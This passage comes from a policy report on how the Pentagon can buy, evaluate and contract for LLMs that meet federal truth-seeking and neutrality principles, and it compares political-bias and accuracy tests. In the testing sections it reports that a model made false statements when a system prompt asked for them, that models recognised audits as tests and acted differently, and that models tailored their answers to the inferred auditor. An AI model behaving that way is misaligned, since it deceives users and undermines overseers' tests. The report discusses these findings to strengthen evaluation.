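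Asking for everything would burden vendors, especially small ones. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, raised this problem in comments on the General Services Administration's (GSA's) draft clause. Many small firms build specialized products on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such a firm can describe its own fine-tuning, but it cannot audit the original developer's training choices. The association also wrote that small businesses often lack the lawyers to interpret vague requirements. It was objecting to GSA's terms, but a military office that demanded a full training history would create the same difficulty and favor the few companies that have one. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that large companies, including Palantir,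 Microsoft and Nvidia, also had major objections to the draft, including to its use of the Unbiased AI Principles.

Vendors also have secrets to protect. Vought advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, and Trump's order contains the same advice. The buyer loses little by following it. The weights of a large model are billions of numbers, and a contracting office could not use them to judge whether the model is politically neutral. It would learn more by asking the model questions. If the weights leaked, a competitor or a foreign government could get a working copy of the product.

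System prompts are a harder case because they are revealing but commercially sensitive, and reading one may make it easier to get around the safeguards. GSA's June 2026 draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). If a Pentagon solicitation had the same exemption, a vendor could call its system prompt a trade secret and withhold the best available evidence on neutrality. It would be better for both sides if the vendor let officials read the prompt in confidence, for example, or submitted only the passages on disputed and uncertain topics.

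### When the seller did not build the model

The Pentagon's attachment tells buyers that sources closer to the original developer can generally supply more information. A reseller may have only a license to sell access. It did not choose the training data, run the tests or write the system prompt, and its agreement with the developer may not entitle it to ask about them. The developer might not even know about the sale. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* says of GSA's June draft that some AI providers have no government contract and may not know they are supporting one.

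GSA's draft clause gave a contractor 30 days after award to certify whether anyone had configured the LLM to comply with foreign laws or policies. Contractors told GSA that commercial developers typically do not share that information with downstream customers (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026). Vought's enhanced list includes a question that closely resembles this one, so a military buyer who asks it should expect many resellers to answer "not known".

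An integrator, which builds the model into a larger product, knows less than the developer about the model but may know much more about the finished product. If the integrator adds a search function, a filter and instructions, the developer may never see them. The buyer then needs the developer's card and the integrator's list of modifications, and neither company can vouch for the whole product.

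If the developer won't cooperate, the contracting officer has the most options before award, while the developer still stands to gain a sale. The officer can let the developer send confidential material directly to the government. The developer may be refusing because the material would otherwise go through a reseller, which may also sell competitors' products. The officer can also look for another seller with closer ties to the developer, or ask whether the developer will sell directly.

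GSA's final clause offers a civilian model for the cases that remain. It took effect on October 19, 2026, the day before Tenaglia signed his memo. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that contractors must make their best efforts to check subcontractors when selecting and overseeing them. They show compliance by passing the terms down to subcontractors, collecting written attestations from them and keeping records of the checks. Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah'* that contractors must also provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the Unbiased AI Principles.

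A Pentagon officer could ask a reseller for something similar: the developer's public documents, a signed statement from the developer if it will give one, and a record of the reseller's questions and the answers it received. This record would show that the reseller tried to get the information, but it is weak evidence about the model. For a tool with serious uses, the office would need to test the model itself, and the developer would only have to provide access.

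The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted more protection than this. It proposed that contractors should not be liable for noncompliance caused by a developer's refusal to cooperate, and that "commercially reasonable efforts" should be enough wherever a contractor needs information from a developer. This is fair for documents that a reseller has no power to obtain, but much less fair as an excuse for how the model behaves. The developer has no contract with the command, so excusing the reseller too would leave nobody responsible for the model's behavior.

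If none of these steps produces enough information, the officer should not buy the product. Vought's instruction to consider the "nuances" of indirect sales could justify accepting less evidence for a low-risk tool, but the officer must still obtain sufficient information.

### Using the documents to choose a winner

If the documents form part of each proposal, as the October memo suggests, the simplest way to use them is as a pass-or-fail check. The solicitation lists the documents, and the government can reject an offer that lacks one. This is quick and needs little expertise, but a vague system card would pass as easily as a detailed one.

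Vought also allowed agencies to use the disclosures more broadly when comparing offers, if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. For example, a command could announce that it will give credit for strong evidence of accuracy on ambiguous questions. Secretary Hegseth seems to want to go further. In the January strategy, he ordered benchmarks for model objectivity "as a primary procurement criterion" (quoted by the R Street Institute). A buyer who wanted to rank offers by those benchmarks would also have to announce that in the solicitation.

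Comparing documents can reward vendors for disclosing less. xAI admitted political bias in its card for Grok 4 but didn't mention the subject in its card for Grok 4.1. If evaluators marked down every admitted weakness, the Grok 4.1 card would score better despite being less informative. They can avoid this by giving credit for the quality of the evidence and treating silence on a requested point as a weakness.

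They also need someone who can tell good evidence from bad. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress dated October 14, 2026, found that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the Pentagon's work on the responsible use of AI, faces workforce challenges. A headquarters directorate is unlikely to be better staffed. McInerny and Brandon tell Interior's technical evaluators to test AI products during source selection as far as feasible. A short trial may suit a team that would struggle to interpret a vendor's benchmark table.

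A losing vendor can protest to the agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the US Court of Federal Claims. They review whether the agency followed the solicitation and the law, whether its judgment was reasonable, and whether any error could have kept the protester from winning. They do not usually decide which product is best. The protester's chances therefore depend heavily on what the agency told vendors in the solicitation.

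If a solicitation asks for the four minimum items without saying they will be compared, and the winner gets extra credit for a fuller system card, the losing company has a good argument that the agency used an unannounced criterion. It would also have a good argument if the agency rejected its offer for lacking a feedback contact but overlooked the same gap in the winner's, or if the winner submitted a card for a different version of the model. A complaint that the winner's card was vague would probably fail, because the solicitation required only a card. A claim that the winning model is biased would probably fail too, unless the evaluators ignored evidence of bias in the documents they had.

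A vendor that considers the request vague or impossible generally has to object before offers are due, so early clarity helps both sides. The Association for Competitive Technology asked GSA to give contractors a high-level description of the government's benchmarks at contract time. A military buyer who intends to score neutrality should provide that description earlier, in the solicitation.

Using an LLM to read the submissions adds another risk. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) reports on a company's lawsuit alleging that the Army used AI inappropriately in making an award. That case isn't about the Unbiased AI Principles, but evaluators who had a chatbot summarize a dozen system cards could face a similar accusation. They would at least need to check the summaries and write their own reasons.

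### The request for the headquarters assistant

The directorate chooses the minimum plus a few enhanced items. It starts from the minimum because its assistant will serve staff inside a headquarters, and officers will review most of what it drafts. It adds the enhanced items because staff will also ask the assistant factual questions, some about disputed foreign and domestic matters, and a wrong or slanted answer could get into a briefing unnoticed. The request might look like the one below, which follows M-26-04. The Pentagon's own form may arrange the items differently.

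| Item | What the directorate asks for | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Product identity | Developer, model name and exact version, and any differences from the public product | Reseller and developer |
| Acceptable use policy | The current policy, with any special terms for military customers | Developer |
| Model or system card | The card for the version on offer | Developer |
| End-user resources | A staff guide that covers known weaknesses and how to check sources | Developer or reseller |
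| Feedback mechanism | A named contact for outputs that violate either principle | Reseller |
| System prompts | Passages on uncertain, contradictory or disputed information, which officials may read in confidence | Developer and reseller |
| Evaluations | Latest results and methods for political bias, and for accuracy on ambiguous questions | Developer |
| Enterprise controls | Whether the assistant can cite sources and accept the command's own instructions | Reseller |
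| Third-party modifications | Every filter, instruction or round of fine-tuning that the reseller added | Reseller |
| Foreign regulations | Any changes to the model made to comply with another government's rules | Developer |

The command needs the product's identity to match the card to the model, although Vought's four items don't include it. The identity also matters because an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude models could be ineligible for a reason unrelated to the principles, however good its documents are. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington has backed the Pentagon's decision to remove those models from its supply chain.

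The directorate does not ask for weights, the location of training or scores in other languages, because its staff work in English and the answers probably would not change its decision. It accepts "not known" as an answer about foreign regulations if the reseller shows that it asked the developer.

The contracting officer makes the first five rows a pass-or-fail requirement. The other five become an evaluation factor, which the solicitation describes as less important than the assistant's performance. If the developer refuses to show its system prompt, the offer stays in the competition but earns less credit, and the directorate includes more questions on disputed subjects in its own trial of the assistant.

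## Testing a model for accuracy and political slant

The directorate will learn from the documents what the developer intended and what it chose to measure, but staff also need to know how the assistant answers their questions. Neither Trump's order nor M-26-04 prescribes a test or a passing score for either principle, and Harper mentions none in the October memo. Buyers who want to check a model have to borrow methods from AI developers and political scientists, who don't agree on what political slant is. Truth-seeking is easier to test, at least where an examiner can look up the right answer.

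### Matching requests from opposed sides

In a paired-prompt test, an examiner gives a model the same task twice, once from each political side, and compares the answers. The examiner might ask for an essay defending Democratic health policy and then for one defending Republican health policy. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it has treated the requests unequally. The examiner can make this comparison without deciding which policy is better.

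Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated version with 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and reviews of evidence. A second model, the grader, assesses the answers mainly for even-handedness, meaning whether both requests in a pair received help of similar depth and quality. The grader also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the tested model refused the task.

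Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. The top models differed more on the other measures. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, compared with 34% for Grok 4, but it refused 5% of requests, while Grok 4 refused almost none.

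Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, although it had found that system prompts can noticeably change the results. This difference may account for some of the five-point gap between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. A military buyer should test the version it is being offered, with the instructions that version will have in use.

Anthropic also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, which could have favored its own models, though two competitors' models still scored higher. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample as well, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic concluded that models grade more consistently than people, but high agreement is easy to reach when most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them.

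Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, on a sample of 250 prompts, the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said the issue was complex, or in which one side got a clearly more persuasive essay, while Claude failed such pairs. The test's prompts and grading instructions are open source, but the Pentagon has removed Anthropic's models from its supply chain, so an office that used the test would presumably need a grader other than Claude. Because graders differ, it could not safely compare its scores with Anthropic's.

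Newer models do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports an even-handedness score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and a drop in refusals from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the gain came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user. Later that month, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than its predecessor.

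By October Anthropic was reporting an even-handedness score of 99% for three models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website and so a weak source, found no pair count, grader or margin of error for that result. It also ran its own test of 36 pairs, using a judge from outside Anthropic, and each of the two Claude models tested passed 34 to 36 of them. A score of 34 out of 36 is consistent with a true rate of about 82% to 98%, so this test could detect only a large problem. If leading models do score 99%, the standard pairs no longer distinguish between them, and a buyer would need harder ones.

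An even-handedness score also doesn't show which side got the better answer in each unequal pair. A model that fails 6% of pairs at random gets the same score as one that always gives conservatives the worse answer in the same 6%. *Clash of Languages* (2026) partly measures the direction of the slant by subtracting the refusal and hedging scores of the "pro" answer from those of the "con" answer. A positive gap means the model refused or hedged more on the "con" request.

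*Clash of Languages* also reports that a model's neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt, which matters for a command whose staff work with allies. Anthropic's pairs mostly concern current US politics, but military staff will also ask about disputes between other countries. *Poli-Bias* (2026) is about measuring LLM bias in international political conflicts. A headquarters could write its own pairs of prompts about disputes in its region, with each prompt asking for one country's case.

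### Grading one answer at a time

An examiner can also grade each answer by itself against a list of faults. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. The neutral question about the border with Mexico asks about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user complains of an invasion and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

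OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking model graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist; and
- refusing a political question without good reason.

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's own examples of objective answers scored above zero. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, so a test without charged questions would have missed most of the bias. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

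OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Those responses include recipes and computer code, so a buyer can learn little from the figure about how often ChatGPT slants its political answers. OpenAI tested only its own models, used one of them as the grader, and left out answers that relied on web search. The test therefore would not catch an assistant that makes a slanted choice of sources when it searches a document library.

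Graders can also work from examples. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), the grader is given a left-wing and a right-wing answer to the same question and rates the model's answer from 1 (strongly left) to 5 (strongly right), with 3 as balanced. A separate score from 0 to 2 measures whether the answer is substantive and reaches a real conclusion. Without this second score, a model could be rated balanced because it never took a position.

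An answer that ends with a firm view on abortion could gain points under the second method for reaching a conclusion but lose points under OpenAI's, which counts such opinions as bias. A command would probably want the model to reach conclusions about evidence but not about abortion, and would have to say so in the grader's instructions.

The test would also need people to check the grading. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) has several AI judges vote on whether an answer ignores trade-offs, frames the issue unfairly, omits one side's facts or moralizes. A majority vote reduces the effect of one judge's quirks but would not correct a bias the judges share, so an official should not reject a vendor based only on their votes.

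### Ratings by people of both parties

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked ordinary Americans to compare pairs of AI answers without knowing which models had written them. They collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people on answers from 24 models to prompts on 30 political topics, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025).

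They perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business account of the study, nearly all the models seemed left-leaning on 18 of 30 questions. One widely used model seemed left-leaning on 24. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Google's models came across as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

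The best feature of this design is that it shows where Republicans and Democrats agree. A Republican who calls an answer liberal may just dislike it, but if Democrats call it liberal too, partisanship is a less likely explanation. People can still see slant in a plain statement of fact, especially one they dislike. This matters less for the topics Westwood and colleagues chose, which were mostly about values, so their method is much better for testing neutrality than accuracy.

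The researchers also found that models told to take a neutral stance gave more ambivalent answers, which raters perceived as less slanted. A military command could add this instruction to its AI assistant, but it should then repeat the accuracy test, because ambivalence is a fault when a question has a clear answer.

Few offices could run a survey on this scale. A command could instead hire a survey firm to show a few dozen answers to a politically balanced panel. That would be wiser than forming a panel from its own staff, which would mean asking them which party they support.

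### Political questionnaires

The easiest test is to give the model a political questionnaire. The examiner asks the model to agree or disagree with statements such as those in the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, then converts the replies into a position on a political map.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed models on the same scale as human voters, using 46 questions on topics such as abortion, gun control and immigration from a 2022 survey of 60,000 Americans. On that scale, strong Democrats averaged −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model scored on the Democratic side, and xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on average.

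The prompt told each model to pretend to be a US voter answering a survey, which a staff officer would not ask it to do. OpenAI similarly objects that multiple-choice tests in general cover a small part of everyday use and can miss bias in longer answers.

A more worrying problem is that models adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) analyzes 30,990 responses from six models, all of which leaned left by default on three questionnaires. Their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of 1,540 items from a national opinion panel, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 most partisan items. When the prompt identified the user as a conservative Republican, the answers shifted a great deal. Some of the usual left-leaning result may therefore come from models inferring who runs political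 tests. A system prompt that mentions a military headquarters might also change the result, though it is unclear in which direction.

A score near the center can also mislead, because a model that picked answers at random would look moderate. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) sets out to test whether single runs of the Political Compass are unreliable, and whether small models score near the center because their replies hardly depend on the questions.

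But the leftward lean probably isn't just an artifact of questionnaires. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models' responses to parliamentary motions with the votes of Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parties. The responses were consistently center-left and more negative toward right-conservative parties, and rewording the prompts did not change the pattern.

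### Do the rankings agree?

Anthropic's paired test and the American raters' scores roughly agree at the extremes. Gemini did best in both. OpenAI's models did worst among the raters and second worst in Anthropic's test, where Meta's Llama 4 came last. The tests covered different versions of these models, so each only loosely supports the other. OpenAI's own evaluation included no competitors, so it can't show how OpenAI's models compare with others. All these rankings are too old to guide a purchase today.

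Models that lean clearly left on questionnaires can score above 90% for even-handedness on paired tests. Questionnaires measure which opinions a model expresses when pressed, while paired tests measure whether it gives both sides equal help. Both results can be true of the same model, just as a speechwriter with strong opinions can write well for either party. The neutrality principle forbids manipulating responses, so for an office assistant the paired test seems closer to what the order requires. A questionnaire is more useful for indicating where to look for slant.

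### The dispute over a neutral baseline

Hall, a researcher on the ratings study, wrote in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not yet offered guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that true neutrality is not feasible, and not always desirable, because people judge it subjectively and because training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias.

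An examiner measuring a model's political slant must first choose a neutral point. One option is the midpoint between the two main US parties, but it moves whenever a party changes its platform, and it ignores everyone whose views fit neither party. The average voter, expert opinion and the center of the Dutch parliament would each give a different neutral point. The government could also treat its own position as neutral. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) observes that the definition of bias in Trump's order points toward support for the government's own position on contentious issues, including DEI. By that standard, a model that wrote equally good essays for and against DEI programs might fail.

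*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* also proposes eight techniques for approximating neutrality, citing the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree. The techniques apply to a single answer, to all of one system's answers, or to all the AI models in use. The Pentagon could seek neutrality across models by giving its staff a choice of models from several developers, but the order applies the principles to each LLM, so this variety would not excuse a slanted model.

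Paired tests avoid much of the problem because the examiner doesn't have to define a political center, only match two requests. But writing the pairs still takes judgment. The counterpart of "defend abortion rights" could be "defend the right to life" or "defend a ban on abortion", and a model might respond differently to each. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and notes that the more qualities an evaluator compares, the fewer models will pass.

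*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) suggests a different baseline, one for a model's influence on users instead of its wording. It judges how an LLM changes its users' views against deliberative opinion polls, which record how people's views change after informed discussion. This standard is attractive for a chatbot that millions of voters consult, but it would be slow and expensive to apply to an office tool.

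The argument for approximating neutrality seems good enough for procurement. A buyer can see without a theory of perfect neutrality that something is wrong with a model that treats a third of matched requests unequally, as Llama 4 did by Anthropic's count. The skeptics' argument is stronger when an official wants to reject a model over a gap of two or three points, which a different choice of pairs could easily reverse. A score also can't prove that a developer encoded a judgment on purpose. To show intent, the buyer needs documents such as the system prompt.

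### Accuracy, uncertainty and calibration

The simplest accuracy test is a set of questions with known answers, but the result depends on how the examiner scores them. If one model answers 100 questions, it might get 70 right and 30 wrong. Another might get 60 right and 10 wrong, and respond "I don't know" to the other 30. The first model is more accurate by the usual measure, the number of correct answers, but it also gives three times as many wrong ones.

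AA-Omniscience, a test covering 41 topics, accounts for this by subtracting wrong answers from right ones and scoring an admission of ignorance as zero. The two imaginary models would score 40 and 50. Anthropic's card reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. The newer model abstained less often, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The net score doesn't show this change, so a buyer should ask for the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

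An office can also set the penalty for wrong answers to suit the work. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *k* points, answering raises a model's score on average only when its probability of being right is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 80% with a penalty of 4. The higher penalty may be more suitable for a tool that summarizes intelligence.

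AA-Omniscience tests a model without documents or web search, so it measures memory. A headquarters assistant will mostly work from documents, and even a model with broad knowledge can misreport them, so the examiner should also check whether each claim matches the source it cites.

The duty to acknowledge uncertainty also requires more than abstaining. A bare "I don't know" is reasonable if the model never learned a casualty figure, but inadequate if it has conflicting records. An examiner can test this by giving the model two reports with different figures and checking whether it mentions both.

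The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a test of social stereotypes, shows how a model can also be too cautious. Some of its questions lack the information needed for an answer, and Mythos 5.1 correctly replied "unknown" to all of them. When the text contained the answer, the model was right 89.9% of the time. It was slightly more likely to wrongly reply "unknown" when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype. Test sets should therefore include answerable questions that look sensitive, because without them a model could pass by hedging on every question.

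Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. The examiner asks the model to give its confidence in each answer as a percentage, groups the answers by confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 75 are right, that group is off by 15 points. If it gives another 100 at 60% and 55 are right, that group is off by 5. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is 10 points and is called the expected calibration error.

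This calibration figure needs to accompany an accuracy score, because a model that was right half the time and always claimed 50% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but not very useful. The model also needs to express its confidence in a form readers can use. If it writes "almost certainly" in a briefing, an examiner can check how often statements with that phrase turn out to be true.

Finally, a model may give false answers even when it can give correct ones. A test called MASK records what a model answers without pressure, then pressures it to contradict those answers. On 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 was honest less often than other recent Claude models, mainly because it was more willing to follow system prompts that asked for false statements. Its reasoning identified claims such as a faked moon landing as false, but it complied because it rated the request low in harm. An agency's own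 instructions could therefore lead a model to make false statements even if it passed every test without them.

### When a party disputes an established fact

A tester might use a pair of prompts to request one essay arguing that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming and another arguing that it is not. The evidence strongly supports the first claim, which Republicans doubt more often than Democrats do. A model that writes both essays with equal conviction is even-handed, but its second essay is wrong. If it adds a correction only to that essay, it is more truthful but less even-handed. The same conflict arises with false claims associated with the left, such as the claim that nuclear power is deadlier than coal.

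The order's wording resolves many of these cases. Its truth-seeking principle applies when a user seeks "factual information or analysis", and its neutrality principle allows a judgment that the user prompted. A model can therefore give an officer the best argument against the scientific consensus on request, perhaps for debate preparation, but it should give the scientific answer when asked what causes warming, regardless of which party dislikes it. Examiners should score factual questions on accuracy and requests for advocacy on whether the model helps each side equally.

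Examiners can still use paired prompts for factual questions. They ask the same question twice, once with a conservative slant and once with a liberal one, and check that the facts in the two answers match. The tone may differ, but a model that changes a crime statistic to suit the user fails on both truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

The examiner still has to decide which facts are settled. Anthropic wants its models to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where multiple legitimate viewpoints exist. Both policies require someone to judge which questions qualify. At the Pentagon, the difficult questions will often concern the department's own policies, such as whether a rule about who may serve affects readiness. A truthful answer would report the studies on each side, including any that contradict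 the official position, and their weaknesses. The examiner should write down the accepted answer and its source before running the test, so that nobody can change the answer after seeing which model won.

### What the Pentagon has for testing

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, quoted by the R Street Institute, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until April 9, to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity". The Pentagon does not appear to have published any by early December, though it may have internal ones. R Street's Mark Dalton accepts that military AI needs to be factually accurate but argues that the requirement "conflates legitimate technical needs with political positioning". His criticism would be easier to assess if the benchmarks were public.

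According to CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, the number of studies benchmarking LLMs rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% concerned defense, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Pentagon to run its own tests instead of relying on vendors, and to keep testing after purchase.

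A project called MYSTIC DEPOT could provide the tools to test models for accuracy and political slant. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, launched it with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* reports that the two agencies asked companies for benchmarks based on government work and for software that can run the same tests on any vendor's AI. The software must work on unclassified and classified networks, score the results, attack models automatically and monitor them over time. Responses were due by March 24.

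DefenseScoop's account of the solicitation does not mention political neutrality. But the harness is meant to assess models against "government-defined criteria", so an agency could also use it to run a set of paired prompts. This would give the agency comparable results across vendors, which Anthropic and OpenAI could not provide with their separate methods. The government would still have to decide what counts as a fair pair.

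The solicitation also calls for "gaming resistance". A political test needs this because a developer could train on Anthropic's public pairs, and models may recognize even a test they haven't seen before. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. Those audits looked for misbehavior in general, so the rates may not apply to political questions. Examiners can reduce the risk by keeping their prompts private and mixing them with ordinary office requests.

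*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of Congress's annual defense authorization act, requires a team led by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to write a broader, standard framework for assessing AI models. That officer's organization appears to have become the Super Intelligence Office, which Soldier Systems (2026) describes as responsible for getting AI tools to troops.

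The framework must include performance standards, documentation requirements, testing procedures, security rules and compliance with ethical principles. It must also explain how the Pentagon can use other agencies' assessments, so a command might not have to repeat a civilian agency's test. Section 1533 doesn't mention political neutrality, although the team may add other elements it considers appropriate.

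The Pentagon had until June 1, 2026 to create the team. The framework is due by June 1, 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. M-26-04 will expire three weeks before that last deadline unless OMB extends it. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year and meets further conditions on its importance and use. The headquarters assistant might have fewer than 500 users, so the directorate can't assume anyone else will test it.

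### Testing the headquarters assistant

The directorate writes 200 pairs of political requests that resemble its staff's work, such as summaries of opposing speeches and background notes on disputed policies. It uses the assistant's real system prompt, hides the product's name from the grader, and has two officers read a sample of the answers. The assistant treats 188 of the 200 pairs even-handedly, a score of 94%.

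A different 200 pairs of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different score. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the standard Wilson method, is about 90% to 97%. This method assumes that the pairs are independent. If the directorate wrote ten variations on each of 20 topics, one badly handled topic could cause several failures, and the real uncertainty would be larger.

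The next step is to see whom the 12 failures favored. In nine the liberal request got the better answer, and in three the conservative one did. If the assistant had no systematic slant, each failure would be like a coin toss. The chance of nine or more heads in 12 tosses is

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 0.073.

Because a slant in either direction would matter, the directorate doubles this probability and gets a *p*-value of about 0.15. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, which would have required a split of at least 10 to 2. The 9-to-3 split is too weak to show a systematic slant.

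The test is also too weak to rule out a slant. Even if three quarters of all the assistant's failures favored liberals, a test with 12 failures would show 10 or more favoring liberals only about 39% of the time. If the test were doubled to 400 pairs and the proportions stayed the same, the failures would split 18 to 6 and the *p*-value would fall to about 0.02. Asking the same 200 pairs again would show how much the answers vary from run to run, but it would not count as 200 new pairs.

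Officers should read all 12 failures in any case. Nine unrelated lapses would be a minor quality problem. If most of the nine were refusals to summarize speeches by one party's members, the cause might be a filter or a line in the reseller's system prompt, which the reseller could change. The directorate would then need new pairs for the retest, because a fix designed around the old failures would almost certainly pass the old pairs.

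## Writing the contract requirement

The directorate now knows how the assistant answers its questions, but the reseller has to keep it performing that way only if the contract requires it. The third October template supplies work-statement language for that requirement, though Harper quotes none of it. Tenaglia described the three templates together as a way to "document, solicit, and enforce" the principles, and enforcement presumably relies mostly on the third.

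Anyone who adapts the template has to decide how strict the duty is, whether it concerns the developer's intentions or the model's answers, and which other companies it binds. The contract also needs rules for testing and replacing the model. Two civilian agencies have already made these choices in complete contract clauses. The Energy Department wrote its clause once, while GSA published two drafts before settling on a text.

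### Work statement or standard clause

A standard clause puts the same legal duty into every contract it covers, while a work statement describes what one buyer wants from one product. If the work statement requires an even-handed assistant, then an assistant that favors one party is a defective delivery, like a generator that produces too little power. The command can reject it or demand a correction, as it could with any other defective purchase.

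A Performance Work Statement should also set out results that the buyer can measure, such as a minimum score on a set of matched requests. An inspector can't measure compliance with a general duty such as "The assistant shall be neutral." In its May letter, the Energy Department tells staff to put minimum accuracy and performance thresholds in the work statement, along with the intended use, its limits, and a plan for testing and reducing bias. A separate clause contains the general duties. This division seems sensible because the right threshold depends on the job and the general duties mostly don't.

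If a contracting officer forgets to include the work statement template, however, the vendor probably has no obligation to the military on truth-seeking or neutrality. In *G.L. Christian and Associates v. United States* (1963), a federal court read a termination clause into an Army housing contract that lacked one, because regulations made the clause mandatory. Courts have since done the same with other mandatory clauses that express important procurement policy. But buyers may reword this template, so a court would have no fixed text to supply.

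The vendor's own terms can also override a work statement. The government's standard terms for commercial purchases rank the parts of a contract for when they conflict. The schedule of supplies and services comes first, and software license agreements have traditionally ranked above attachments and specifications, where buyers usually put the work statement. A license that disclaims all promises about accuracy might therefore override a work statement that requires accuracy. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of its clause, avoids this by treating the clause as part of the schedule and giving it priority over any commercial agreement. A military buyer could do the same by adding one sentence to the contract.

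Tenaglia could have written a standard clause. *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39* sets out the class deviation he had already used to replace the Pentagon's rules on buying information technology. But those rules cover technology for national security systems, which M-26-04 exempts. A clause there would have needed an exception to avoid extending the principles to classified work. With a work statement, each buyer can decide whether the principles apply to a particular system.

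### The Energy Department's clause

Energy's clause, dated April 2026 and issued on May 8, applies to a contractor's AI systems in general, including LLMs. The contractor must design, configure, operate and maintain them so that they do not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in their default behavior. Default behavior is what a model does when the user hasn't asked for a particular perspective. For example, a model can write the best argument for a carbon tax if an analyst requests it, but when asked only how a carbon tax works, it should explain the tax without arguing for or against it.

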